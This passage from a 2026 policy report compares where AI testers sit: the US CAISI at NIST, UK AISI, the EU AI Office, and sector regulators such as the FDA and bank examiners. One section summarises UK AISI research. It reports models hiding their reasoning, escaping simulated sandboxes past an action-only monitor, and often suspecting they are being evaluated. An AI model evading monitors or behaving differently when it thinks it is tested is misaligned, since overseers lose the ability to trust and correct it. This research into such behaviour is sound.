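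Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* summarizes the terms. A developer gives the center access to a model before release and may supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure its capabilities. Specialists from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group focused on AI and national security, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities. The center tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to change. Testers can examine the model again after release.

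By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is roughly two a month since the first agreements, a respectable pace for a small office. Outsiders can't judge the quality of most of these evaluations because the center has published only a few. In late 2024 it released joint reports with UK AISI on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The two evaluations that Budd cites, from September 2025 and May 2026, both concern models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This may be because the center depends on its American partners for access, but it gives readers a lopsided picture of the center's work.

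The agreements suit testing before release but are of little use in an investigation. They cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they would offer little help to a state that suspects a chatbot of misleading customers. They also do not require a developer to hand over emails or incident logs.

The Commerce Department removed its page about the new agreements within a week of the May announcement. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that by May 11 the link led to an error message, and later to the center's site. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal may have been routine website maintenance, but a government that wants the public to trust its tests should keep the terms publicly available.

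### A director replaced within days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, and then replaced him with Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. An unnamed department official thanked Burns and confirmed the change (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

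The reported reason for Burns's departure comes from anonymous sources. According to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), they told the Washington Post that Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. They said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was fighting the administration over military use of its models. Mitchell's sources say Burns was still going through the hiring process and that Commerce made the decision.

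The difference matters when judging NIST as a host. It is normal for a department to change its mind about a candidate. But if the White House overruled the department because of a quarrel with one company, the choice of chief tester depends on which companies the White House favors. Choosing this way would also rule out many of the people who know how to do the job, because much of the experience in testing frontier models comes from working at a developer.

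### The June order and the halt to publication

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models are covered.

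NIST's role is small. The order requires the three agencies to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, while they design the process. It also lists the officials whom the NSA's director must consult about the threshold, none of whom are from Commerce.

Developers of covered models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts.

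There is a good case for using the NSA, whose staff know how skilled attackers work and can try secret techniques that most NIST scientists have never seen. But the order deals only with cyber abilities. Outsiders also cannot repeat a classified test, and a state attorney general could not show its result to a jury. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

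On June 9 the Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and testing was to continue internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda. The evidence for the instruction and its purpose therefore comes from unnamed sources. The evidence that the center stopped publishing its research is much stronger, because the Associated Press stated it as fact five months later in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

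Security is a plausible reason for a pause, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals choose a tool, but it explains a short pause better than a long one. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites a White House official as saying that the agencies finished the voluntary review framework by its August 1 deadline. The center was still not publishing in November. Budd, who supports the administration's aims on cybersecurity, asked the administration to let the center publish where possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

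### The decisions on Anthropic and OpenAI

In the second week of June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the result as effectively a licensing regime, which came less than two weeks after Trump signed an order disclaiming one. According to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*, the White House then asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users.

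CAISSI's tests seem to have had little influence in either case. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports that the center apparently tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline and that Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities. It attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Fall was not among the seven officials Politico had named as taking part in the first discussions of Mythos. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

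Most of this comes from anonymous sources, and a test can shape a decision even if the tester takes no part in making it. Transformer also notes, and readers can check, that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with these models list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. But the companies choose what goes into these documents, and CAISI's classified findings would not appear in them.

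The Commerce Department had both the staff who could test the model and the power to restrict it. But its Bureau of Industry and Security, whose head was among Politico's seven, runs export controls, while the testers work at NIST. Putting auditors in the same department as an enforcer will not make the enforcer wait for their results unless a rule requires it to.

### Reporting to the White House

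Fall resigned on July 20, three months after he took the job. The department confirmed this on the record to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and said that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as the center's acting director. An official said that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the center still had no permanent director, and Raman, who had joined NIST only on June 30, was running it alongside the rest of the institute.

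Sometime between Fall's departure and mid-October, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The change of name gave the center no new powers.

On October 12 the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). An unnamed White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with Commerce. An unnamed senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns was removed.

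The Associated Press reported on November 8 that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, also anonymous. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The two news organizations cite different kinds of insiders but describe a shift in the same direction, so the shift itself is fairly credible. They disagree on its form, and outsiders cannot tell whether the three officials have moved. If they have, the center's leaders now report to one of the men who reportedly stopped its publications.

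An informal arrangement is harder to check than an official transfer, which would leave an order stating who can cancel a test or hold back a result. Under an informal arrangement, the organization chart still shows NIST in charge, and an outsider who asks who approved a decision may get an accurate answer without learning who made the decision.

Some people think the center should be closer to the president because that could bring it more attention and money. The events of June support the argument about attention, since the people who decided what would happen to Anthropic's models were in or near the White House. A tester who works near them has a better chance of telling them whether a feared ability is real or exaggerated. Britain's example also offers some support, since UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

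The argument that White House supervision would bring the center more money is less convincing. Congress sets the center's budget, which is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, and the White House can ask for more without supervising the testers. Working close to the president also suits testers who give advice better than testers who produce evidence. A president can use a confidential assessment from people he trusts, but a court or a foreign government will want to know that nobody with an interest in the result could change it.

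### The scientific integrity policy

On August 19, 2026, the Commerce Department replaced the policy meant to protect its scientists, including those at NIST. In an October 14 letter, Senator Wyden, a Democrat, told Lutnick that the department had quietly removed "explicit prohibitions against political interference" (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026). He listed NIST among the bodies at risk but did not mention CAISSI.

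The policy supports his account. Under the January 2025 version, findings could not be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes", according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. The Commerce Department's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) contains no such ban. It defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and scientific integrity in terms of honesty, objectivity and transparency. A scientist could argue that suppressing a sound report violates transparency, but would have to rely on that general term.

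The department also changed how it handles complaints. A full-time career official used to oversee the policy and publish a yearly report on complaints, according to Platypus Economics, a newsletter that compared the two versions. Now any senior employee can hold the job, and that officer reports to the deputy secretary, a political appointee. Bureaus with their own procedures send the officer confidential reports twice a year. NIST may keep its own integrity rules, but they must not conflict with the department's.

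The new version is stricter in some ways. It sets deadlines for investigations, requires corrections even for honest errors, and sends the inspector general complaints about people who work directly for the secretary or deputy secretary. These provisions deal mainly with scientists who cheat. An appointee who tells an honest scientist to keep a result private has not clearly broken any of them.

The halt to CAISSI's reports began ten weeks before the change, while the old ban was still in force, so the change cannot have caused it. The ban did not prevent the halt either. Officials could say they were acting for security and not "for political purposes", and the center's staff could not turn to an outside body to test that claim quickly. The loss of the old wording therefore matters less for what happened in June than for what staff can argue if it happens again. A federal regulation also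 protects the Census Bureau and other statistical agencies from undue influence, but it does not cover NIST, which is not a statistical agency.

### Commerce's duty to promote growth

CAISI shares the Commerce Department's job of promoting American business. When Lutnick reorganized the center in June 2025, NIST (2025) described it as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. That role can conflict with auditing, because a contact point succeeds when companies like dealing with it, while an auditor sometimes has to deliver results they hate.

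Keeping results on American models private while publishing those on DeepSeek is what one would expect from a department that promotes American industry. But a department trying to protect sales would not have driven a leading American developer's best models off the market in 2026, and the reported reason for the publication halt was national security. The center's trouble that year came mostly from politics and rival agencies. The department's growth mission remains a risk, and it could matter more under a secretary who is closer to the developers.

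Two unnamed sources told Transformer that some members of Congress have discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department). The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with secret work, but it also has a computing agreement with AI companies. The War Department buys AI and has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so testers there would be evaluating the models of a company their department is fighting in court. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would take the center out of NIST but leave it in Commerce, where it would license independent verification organizations. NIST would no longer manage the center, but Commerce's growth mission would remain unchanged.

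### What a law would have changed

CAISSI exists by the choice of a president and a commerce secretary, and no statute sets out its duties. Obernolte's narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would change that. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on June 25, 2026. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version before the committee, would establish the center within NIST for five years and fix its name as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

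Legal status would stop a secretary from closing the center on his own, but nobody tried to close it in 2026. Another clause, more relevant to June's events, would entitle the director to join any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convenes, and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Fall could then have insisted on joining the discussions about Mythos. The others could still have ignored him, and the clause would not have required Lutnick to wait for a test before imposing export controls.

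The bill would require the Commerce secretary to appoint a director within three months of its enactment, but it sets no term of office and no deadline for filling later vacancies. A fixed term alone would probably have changed little. Burns lost the post before or just after he started, and Fall resigned, so a term might not have kept either of them in office. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics had a four-year term, and Trump still dismissed her. Protection against dismissal without cause would be stronger, but the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on FTC commissioners makes it uncertain how much of this protection Congress can provide. Congress could more safely require the secretary to explain in writing, within a few days, why a director has left, which would at least have settled who removed Burns.

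A duty to publish would have made the most difference. The bill leaves publication to the director, who "may" release any evaluation. An acting director who also runs NIST for the president is unlikely to publish one against the White House's wishes. The original bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), at least required the director to publish standards and good practices, but the substitute dropped that requirement.

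The law could instead require the center to publish the version tested, the dangers examined, the number of trials and the main result within 60 days of a model's release, with a written notice of anything withheld for security. Under such a law, officials who wanted nothing published in June would have had to invoke the security exception for each model, and Congress could have counted the exceptions. Developers might stop volunteering their models for testing, however. Face recognition companies tolerate publication, but a good NIST score helps them win customers, and the developer of a famous chatbot has less to gain. Congress could reduce that risk by making access compulsory, which the bill does not do.

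The bill also says that the commerce secretary "may" study moving the center out of NIST. Transformer describes the bill as calling for this study, but Lutnick could decide against it. The study would consider moving the center only to other parts of the Commerce Department.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the center's 2026 appropriation, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee meanwhile gave the center extra work on AI agents and AI systems that do AI research.

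The most important clause for enforcers limits how information that companies give the center can be used. The center could not publish it without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. This protection would encourage developers to be candid. It is unclear whether it would also cover the center's own test results, or whether a lawsuit under an ordinary consumer protection law counts as regulating. A developer that had shown the center alarming results from an internal test could ask a court to keep the center's copy out of a state's case. If the court agreed, the attorney general would have to learn of the test some other way and subpoena the original results from the company.

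## Placing auditors in a dedicated AI institute

A government can also create a dedicated organization for AI testing, whose staff don't also handle lawsuits or inspect fuel pumps. Britain and the European Union have both done this but gave their organizations different enforcement powers. UK AISI tests frontier models but cannot punish anyone. The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can demand access to a model, test it and open a case that can lead to a fine for the developer.

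### UK AISI's place in government

Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute in November 2023, and it spent its first years in the science and technology department. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged that department with the business department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now holds posts in both the merged department and the Cabinet Office. The merged department promotes British business and trade, while the Cabinet Office works for the prime minister. Narayan therefore has to think about growth as well as safety, as an American commerce secretary does.

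The institute has unusually good access to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. In September its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became its vice-chair and an adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On November 29 the institute wrote to Burnham that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing its uncertainty. He read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), and his office published it that afternoon.

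Parliament has found the institute harder to reach. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it requested in July. No statute sets out the institute's duties, so its influence depends on a prime minister who wants to hear from it.

### What UK AISI tests and who gets the results

UK AISI tests models before and after release, using access that developers give voluntarily. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Narayan writes in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that it has "over a hundred" technical staff. They focus on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, criminal misuse and systems that act on their own.

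The AI Security Institute usually tells the developer about a weakness first, so that the developer can strengthen the model's safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way before release. The institute also works closely with defense science agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends British networks. Since October, the institute and the Centre have been planning how the government should respond to an incident involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

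None of these recipients can fine a developer for breaking a promise. Transformer reports that the institute's work also informs regulatory regimes, but no statute specifies when it must pass a finding to a regulator. If its testers found that a company had lied to the public about a safeguard, they would have to decide for themselves whether telling an enforcer was worth losing the company's cooperation.

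The AI Security Institute publishes much more about its methods and general trends than about individual products. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from more than 30 systems. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, is popular with other national institutes, and in June 2026 the institute released more of the code behind its evaluations. An enforcer can use these tools without asking anyone, and a defendant can rerun the same tests, which makes disputes about method easier to settle.

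Some of this research is directly useful in consumer cases. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks. It covers text and speech in five languages. A state investigating a chatbot that poses as a psychiatrist could start with this test, although a court would still want to know how that chatbot behaved with real customers.

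### The December 2026 report on monitoring

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI reported that this check is becoming less reliable. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), and recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. It concluded that no other method can yet fully replace reading visible reasoning.

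This work had been under way since at least May, when *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts from developers, government, nonprofits and universities to describe how audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident might each become harder. The December report added measurements.

A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases, which should worry anyone who designs tests. Considering the possibility is different from believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave normally. Suppose, though, that a model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of trials and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves in 1% of the rest. Only about 12 of 300 trials would then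 be informative, and the chance of seeing even one failure would be about 11%. Testers would need roughly 7,500 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, compared with 299 if the model never considered that it might be in a test.

A complaint-driven unit would be unlikely to do this research, because customers don't complain that a model's reasoning has become harder to read and no law requires it to be readable. Enforcers still need the findings. California's case against OpenAI depends partly on what the company's monitoring could detect. A technologist who treats an agent's written reasoning as a full record of why it acted could mislead the court.

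### What companies and Washington can withhold

In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite Politico for the request, report that access resumed after 17 days. Developers usually provide a model only shortly before launch, so an interruption that long can cover the whole testing period. The institute could still test a model through an ordinary account after release, or download it without permission if the developer published its weights, but it would lose the chance to get flaws fixed before release.

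The June export controls on Anthropic also showed that testing models gave Britain no say in whether British companies could use them. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of a handful of organizations that had tested the Mythos and Fable models before release. Another speaker said that President Trump then gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make the models unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen.

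Even when Washington does not interfere, a developer that volunteers a model for testing can choose the version, the timing and what the testers may disclose. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions protect real secrets, but readers cannot tell which ones do. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. That last gap is probably the most serious, because a developer can still release a model after an alarming test result.

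### Proposals to give UK AISI legal powers

The Labour government once promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated purpose was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so the promise did not include a power to compel them. Press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* described a planned bill that would also have made companies' voluntary safety commitments binding. When asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for the institute, a minister replied only that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

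The incidents of summer 2026 revived the idea. At an event in Parliament in September, researchers and lawmakers called for a statutory footing and for licenses for advanced AI (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). The campaign group ControlAI wants to go further and turn UK AISI into a regulator that sets and enforces safety standards. The Commons committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers over model access, the lack of rules on incident reporting, and the lack of any power to stop a release.

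The government has moved toward some of this through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on October 19 to help it understand how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. In a critical opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the clause much more broadly, saying ministers could inspect an AI developer anywhere in the world, test its models and impose sanctions if an energy company or data center relied on them. Both descriptions could be right, because a broadly worded clause can have a narrow stated purpose. A month later, the committee still counted model access as a gap.

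On December 5 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Blaise Metreweli, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, just as aircraft and drug makers already submit to safety checks. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring such tests. He argued that the leading developers are in the United States and China, and that a British rule could cut off the country's access to technology it needs for its defense, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Narayan had earlier told Reuters that he would consider compulsory testing if it would help, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Burnham supports independent verification, possibly by experts stationed inside the labs, but wants to start by negotiating it with other countries during Britain's G20 presidency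 in 2027.

Reynolds' argument has some force. Britain is a modest market for companies of this size, and a developer that dislikes a British test could launch there a few months late. But the argument applies more to a power to block releases than to a duty to report accidents, which would not delay any product. It also assumes that a voluntary system protects access, and the 17 days in September showed that it may not. A British statute would not have helped much then either, since a developer facing opposite demands from the British and American governments would probably obey the American one.

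A law would do more when a company decides, without government pressure, that the testers are inconvenient. It could also impose a duty to publish, which Obernolte's bill in Congress lacks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead suggest making the institute less dependent on early access by having it do more research on how to verify developers' claims and trace what AI agents have done. They warn against overstretching its technical staff, which is a danger if the same people also have to run a licensing system.

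### What the EU AI Office can demand

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, the European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it entrusts the work to the AI Office. The duties on developers began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

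| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 52 | A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once it knows that a model meets, or will meet, the test for "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models |
| 89 | The Office monitors compliance, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer |
| 90 | A scientific panel can alert the Office to a model that it suspects of posing a specific risk across the EU |
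| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information |
| 92 | The Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can demand access to it and appoint outside experts to do the work |
| 93 | The Commission can require a developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

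Suppose the panel suspects that a new model can help amateurs break into the computers that run a power grid. The panel's alert would let the Office investigate the risk without first alleging that the developer had broken a rule, which a state attorney general can seldom do. The Office would normally talk to the developer first, then demand its internal test results under Article 91. If it still had concerns, it would consult a board of national representatives and evaluate the model itself. If the tests raised a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission could order safeguards or take the model off the market. The developer can offer commitments at that stage, and the Commission can make them binding.

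The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access or giving misleading answers, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The developer can see the case against it and respond before the Commission decides, and can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

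These powers have limits. Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "source code" but not weights, so a developer could dispute a demand for weights. None of the articles above lets officials search a company's offices, which the Commission can do when it investigates large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act also applies mainly to models that reach the European market, so the AI Office may have no legal right to see a model that a developer uses only internally, though UK AISI can ask to see one.

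The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a "digital omnibus", a package of changes meant to simplify its technology rules. Negotiators reached a political agreement on May 7, according to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*. WSGR Data Advisor's August account, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), confirms that the package left the Commission's start date and the maximum fine for model developers unchanged. The larger issue for the Office was its authority over finished products. Article 75 already let it monitor an AI product whose maker also built the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. The Commission's original omnibus proposal, from November 2025, would have made the Office the sole supervisor of most such products and of AI built into the largest online platforms. That would suit an office with model specialists, but many ordinary consumer problems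 would also take up their time.

### The Office's staff, contractors and first cases

The Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025. This included lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators, so the number able to test a frontier model was much smaller. The Office also promotes the use of AI in Europe, which conflicts with its enforcement mission. Its new lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, will advise on innovation and adoption as well as on model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

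Outside specialists fill some of the gaps. In July 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help over three years. The work covers risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, along with software for testing AI agents. Contractors let a small office cover biology and computer security without hiring a full team in each. But the people who understand a test may leave when their contract ends, and the Office may need them years later to defend the result in court. Experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must also be independent of AI developers, which is a strict condition because developers pay for much of the testing in the field.

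The scientific panel has 60 independent experts and first met around the time the enforcement powers began. Like UK AISI, it can warn about a model before anyone has complained, but the panel's warnings have a formal legal effect. GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act* describes the Office's public complaint tool, its secure channel for whistleblowers and a separate complaint route for companies that build on other developers' models. With the panel and these channels, the Office can in principle choose its subjects by risk as well as by complaint, though it is doubtful that it has enough engineers to do both.

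So far the Office has mostly talked to developers. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and has held them since 2025. When its new powers took effect, it planned to continue the dialogues and named no company under formal investigation, so outsiders have had no evaluation to judge.

A first case could be slow, judging by the Commission's record with online platforms. The Digital Services Act's duties on the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, the social network, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. The Commission issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, two years after that case began. A frontier model may be obsolete after two years, so orders and binding commitments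 will probably matter more than fines.

### Whether the power to fine ends cooperation

Opponents of giving UK AISI enforcement powers fear that developers would then stop volunteering their models. The European evidence only partly supports this fear. Most of the relevant developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how to assess and reduce serious risks, and they kept meeting the AI Office's staff as the date for fines approached. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signing gives a developer an easier way to show that it complies with the EU AI Act, so the prospect of fines probably encouraged cooperation.

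Developers seem to have given more access to testers who cannot punish them. Narayan said that Britain's access to frontier models before release was "really, really unique" and that only the United States shared it. He had an interest in saying so, and the difference has other causes. UK AISI started earlier, built a strong technical reputation and asked for early access, whereas the AI Act mainly requires developers to provide notices, documents and risk assessments. The comparison would be much more informative if the Office had asked for every model two weeks before launch and developers had refused.

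Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures offer limited support to critics who use them to warn against regulation, because the UK had no law on frontier models and the EU's extra four percentage points also reflect its rules on data and competition. A company that launches late in Europe may also still be talking to the AI Office.

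The clearest loss of cooperation happened in September to UK AISI, which has no power to fine. The institute had done nothing to alarm the developers, who were responding to a request from their own government, the United States. The US government has also put pressure on European enforcement. Weeks after X was fined, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

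An open case affects a developer differently from the possibility of one, and nobody yet knows how candid a developer will be with the AI Office's engineers once the engineers' colleagues have begun proceedings against it. OpenAI's alleged response to California's subpoena suggests that lawyers take over quickly. The Office, like CalPrivacy, could limit the loss of candor by publishing a rule on when its technical staff may pass on what companies tell them.

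South Korea separates testing from enforcement. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides a legal basis for a national AI safety institute, so the institute's existence doesn't depend on one minister's support. The institute sits in a state-funded research organization, and its testers don't decide on penalties. The science ministry investigates violations and imposes fines. But fines under the Act are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, so it is not yet clear from South Korea's experience whether developers would stay open with testers whose results could lead to fines of hundreds of millions of dollars.

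## Placing auditors in sector regulators, alone or with a shared team

A dedicated institute knows models well but rarely knows the businesses that use them. A sector regulator supervises a single industry, such as medicine or banking, and often decides who may operate in it. For example, a general AI tester can count the mistakes made by software that looks for strokes on brain scans. A medical regulator also knows that a missed stroke can disable a patient, while a false alarm may take up a minute of a radiologist's time. It knows that hospitals keep both the scan and the later diagnosis, and that a busy doctor may put off reading the scans the software didn't flag.

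The records that companies keep also differ between industries, and sometimes within one. Most US mortgage lenders must report the race, ethnicity and sex of applicants, so a bank examiner can compare approval rates between groups. For most other consumer loans, federal rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants for this information. An examiner knows this before designing a test, while a newcomer might spend a month requesting data that lenders don't have.

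### How the FDA reviews AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by mid-2025, most of them for reading medical images. Nearly all reached the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker states the intended use, describes its test data and reports the results. FDA reviewers aim to decide within 90 days, not counting time waiting for the maker's answers.

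Reviewers normally judge the maker's evidence without running the software themselves, so much of their skill is in spotting what is missing from the evidence. If stroke software catches 95 of 100 strokes, its true detection rate is probably between 89% and 98%. But if only ten of those strokes were scanned on one brand of machine and the software caught eight, its rate on that brand could be from 44% to 97%. A reviewer who knows that hospitals use several brands will ask for more scans.

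The FDA also has a way to handle frequent product changes, which are a problem for AI auditors. A 2022 law lets a maker include a "predetermined change control plan" in its submission. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks those changes could create. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without a new submission. An enforcer could write a similar plan into a settlement over a chatbot.

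After release, makers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, usually within 30 days, and the FDA can inspect factories and records. These checks matter because review before sale misses some problems. A 2025 analysis in JAMA Health Forum found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

The FDA's staffing has been unstable. In February 2025 it dismissed many recently hired device reviewers, then asked some of them back within about a week. In March the health department announced 3,500 job cuts at the agency but said they would spare reviewers and inspectors.

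A product's intended use also limits the FDA's authority. A general chatbot sold without medical claims usually isn't a medical device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The agency's reviewers may therefore examine a narrow stroke detector closely but never review a chatbot that tells a patient to stay at home.

### How bank examiners check models

Bank supervisors mostly check whether a bank has tested its own models properly. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on this testing in 2011. A bank keeps an inventory of its models, and people who did not build a model validate it by examining its logic and data, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough knowledge and authority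 to force a change.

An examiner picks models from the bank's inventory, reads the validation reports and questions the validators. Suppose a model predicted that 3% of 10,000 borrowers would default, and 360 did instead of 300. If defaults were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in several thousand times. But defaults rise together in a recession, so the examiner has to ask whether the model was wrong or the economy changed. The validators should already have asked this, and the examiner can criticize the bank if they did not.

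This method lets a few examiners cover thousands of models. It would also suit the Illinois audits of frontier developers, where the state will have to judge somebody else's audit. The method fails if the bank's validators and the examiner miss the same problems, which could well happen with generative AI. In April 2026 the federal bank agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a more flexible version that excludes generative AI and AI agents. Banks still have to manage the risks of those systems, but examiners have no agreed method for checking them.

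Staffing is a problem here as well. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve Board announced that it would shrink its supervision division from nearly 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026.

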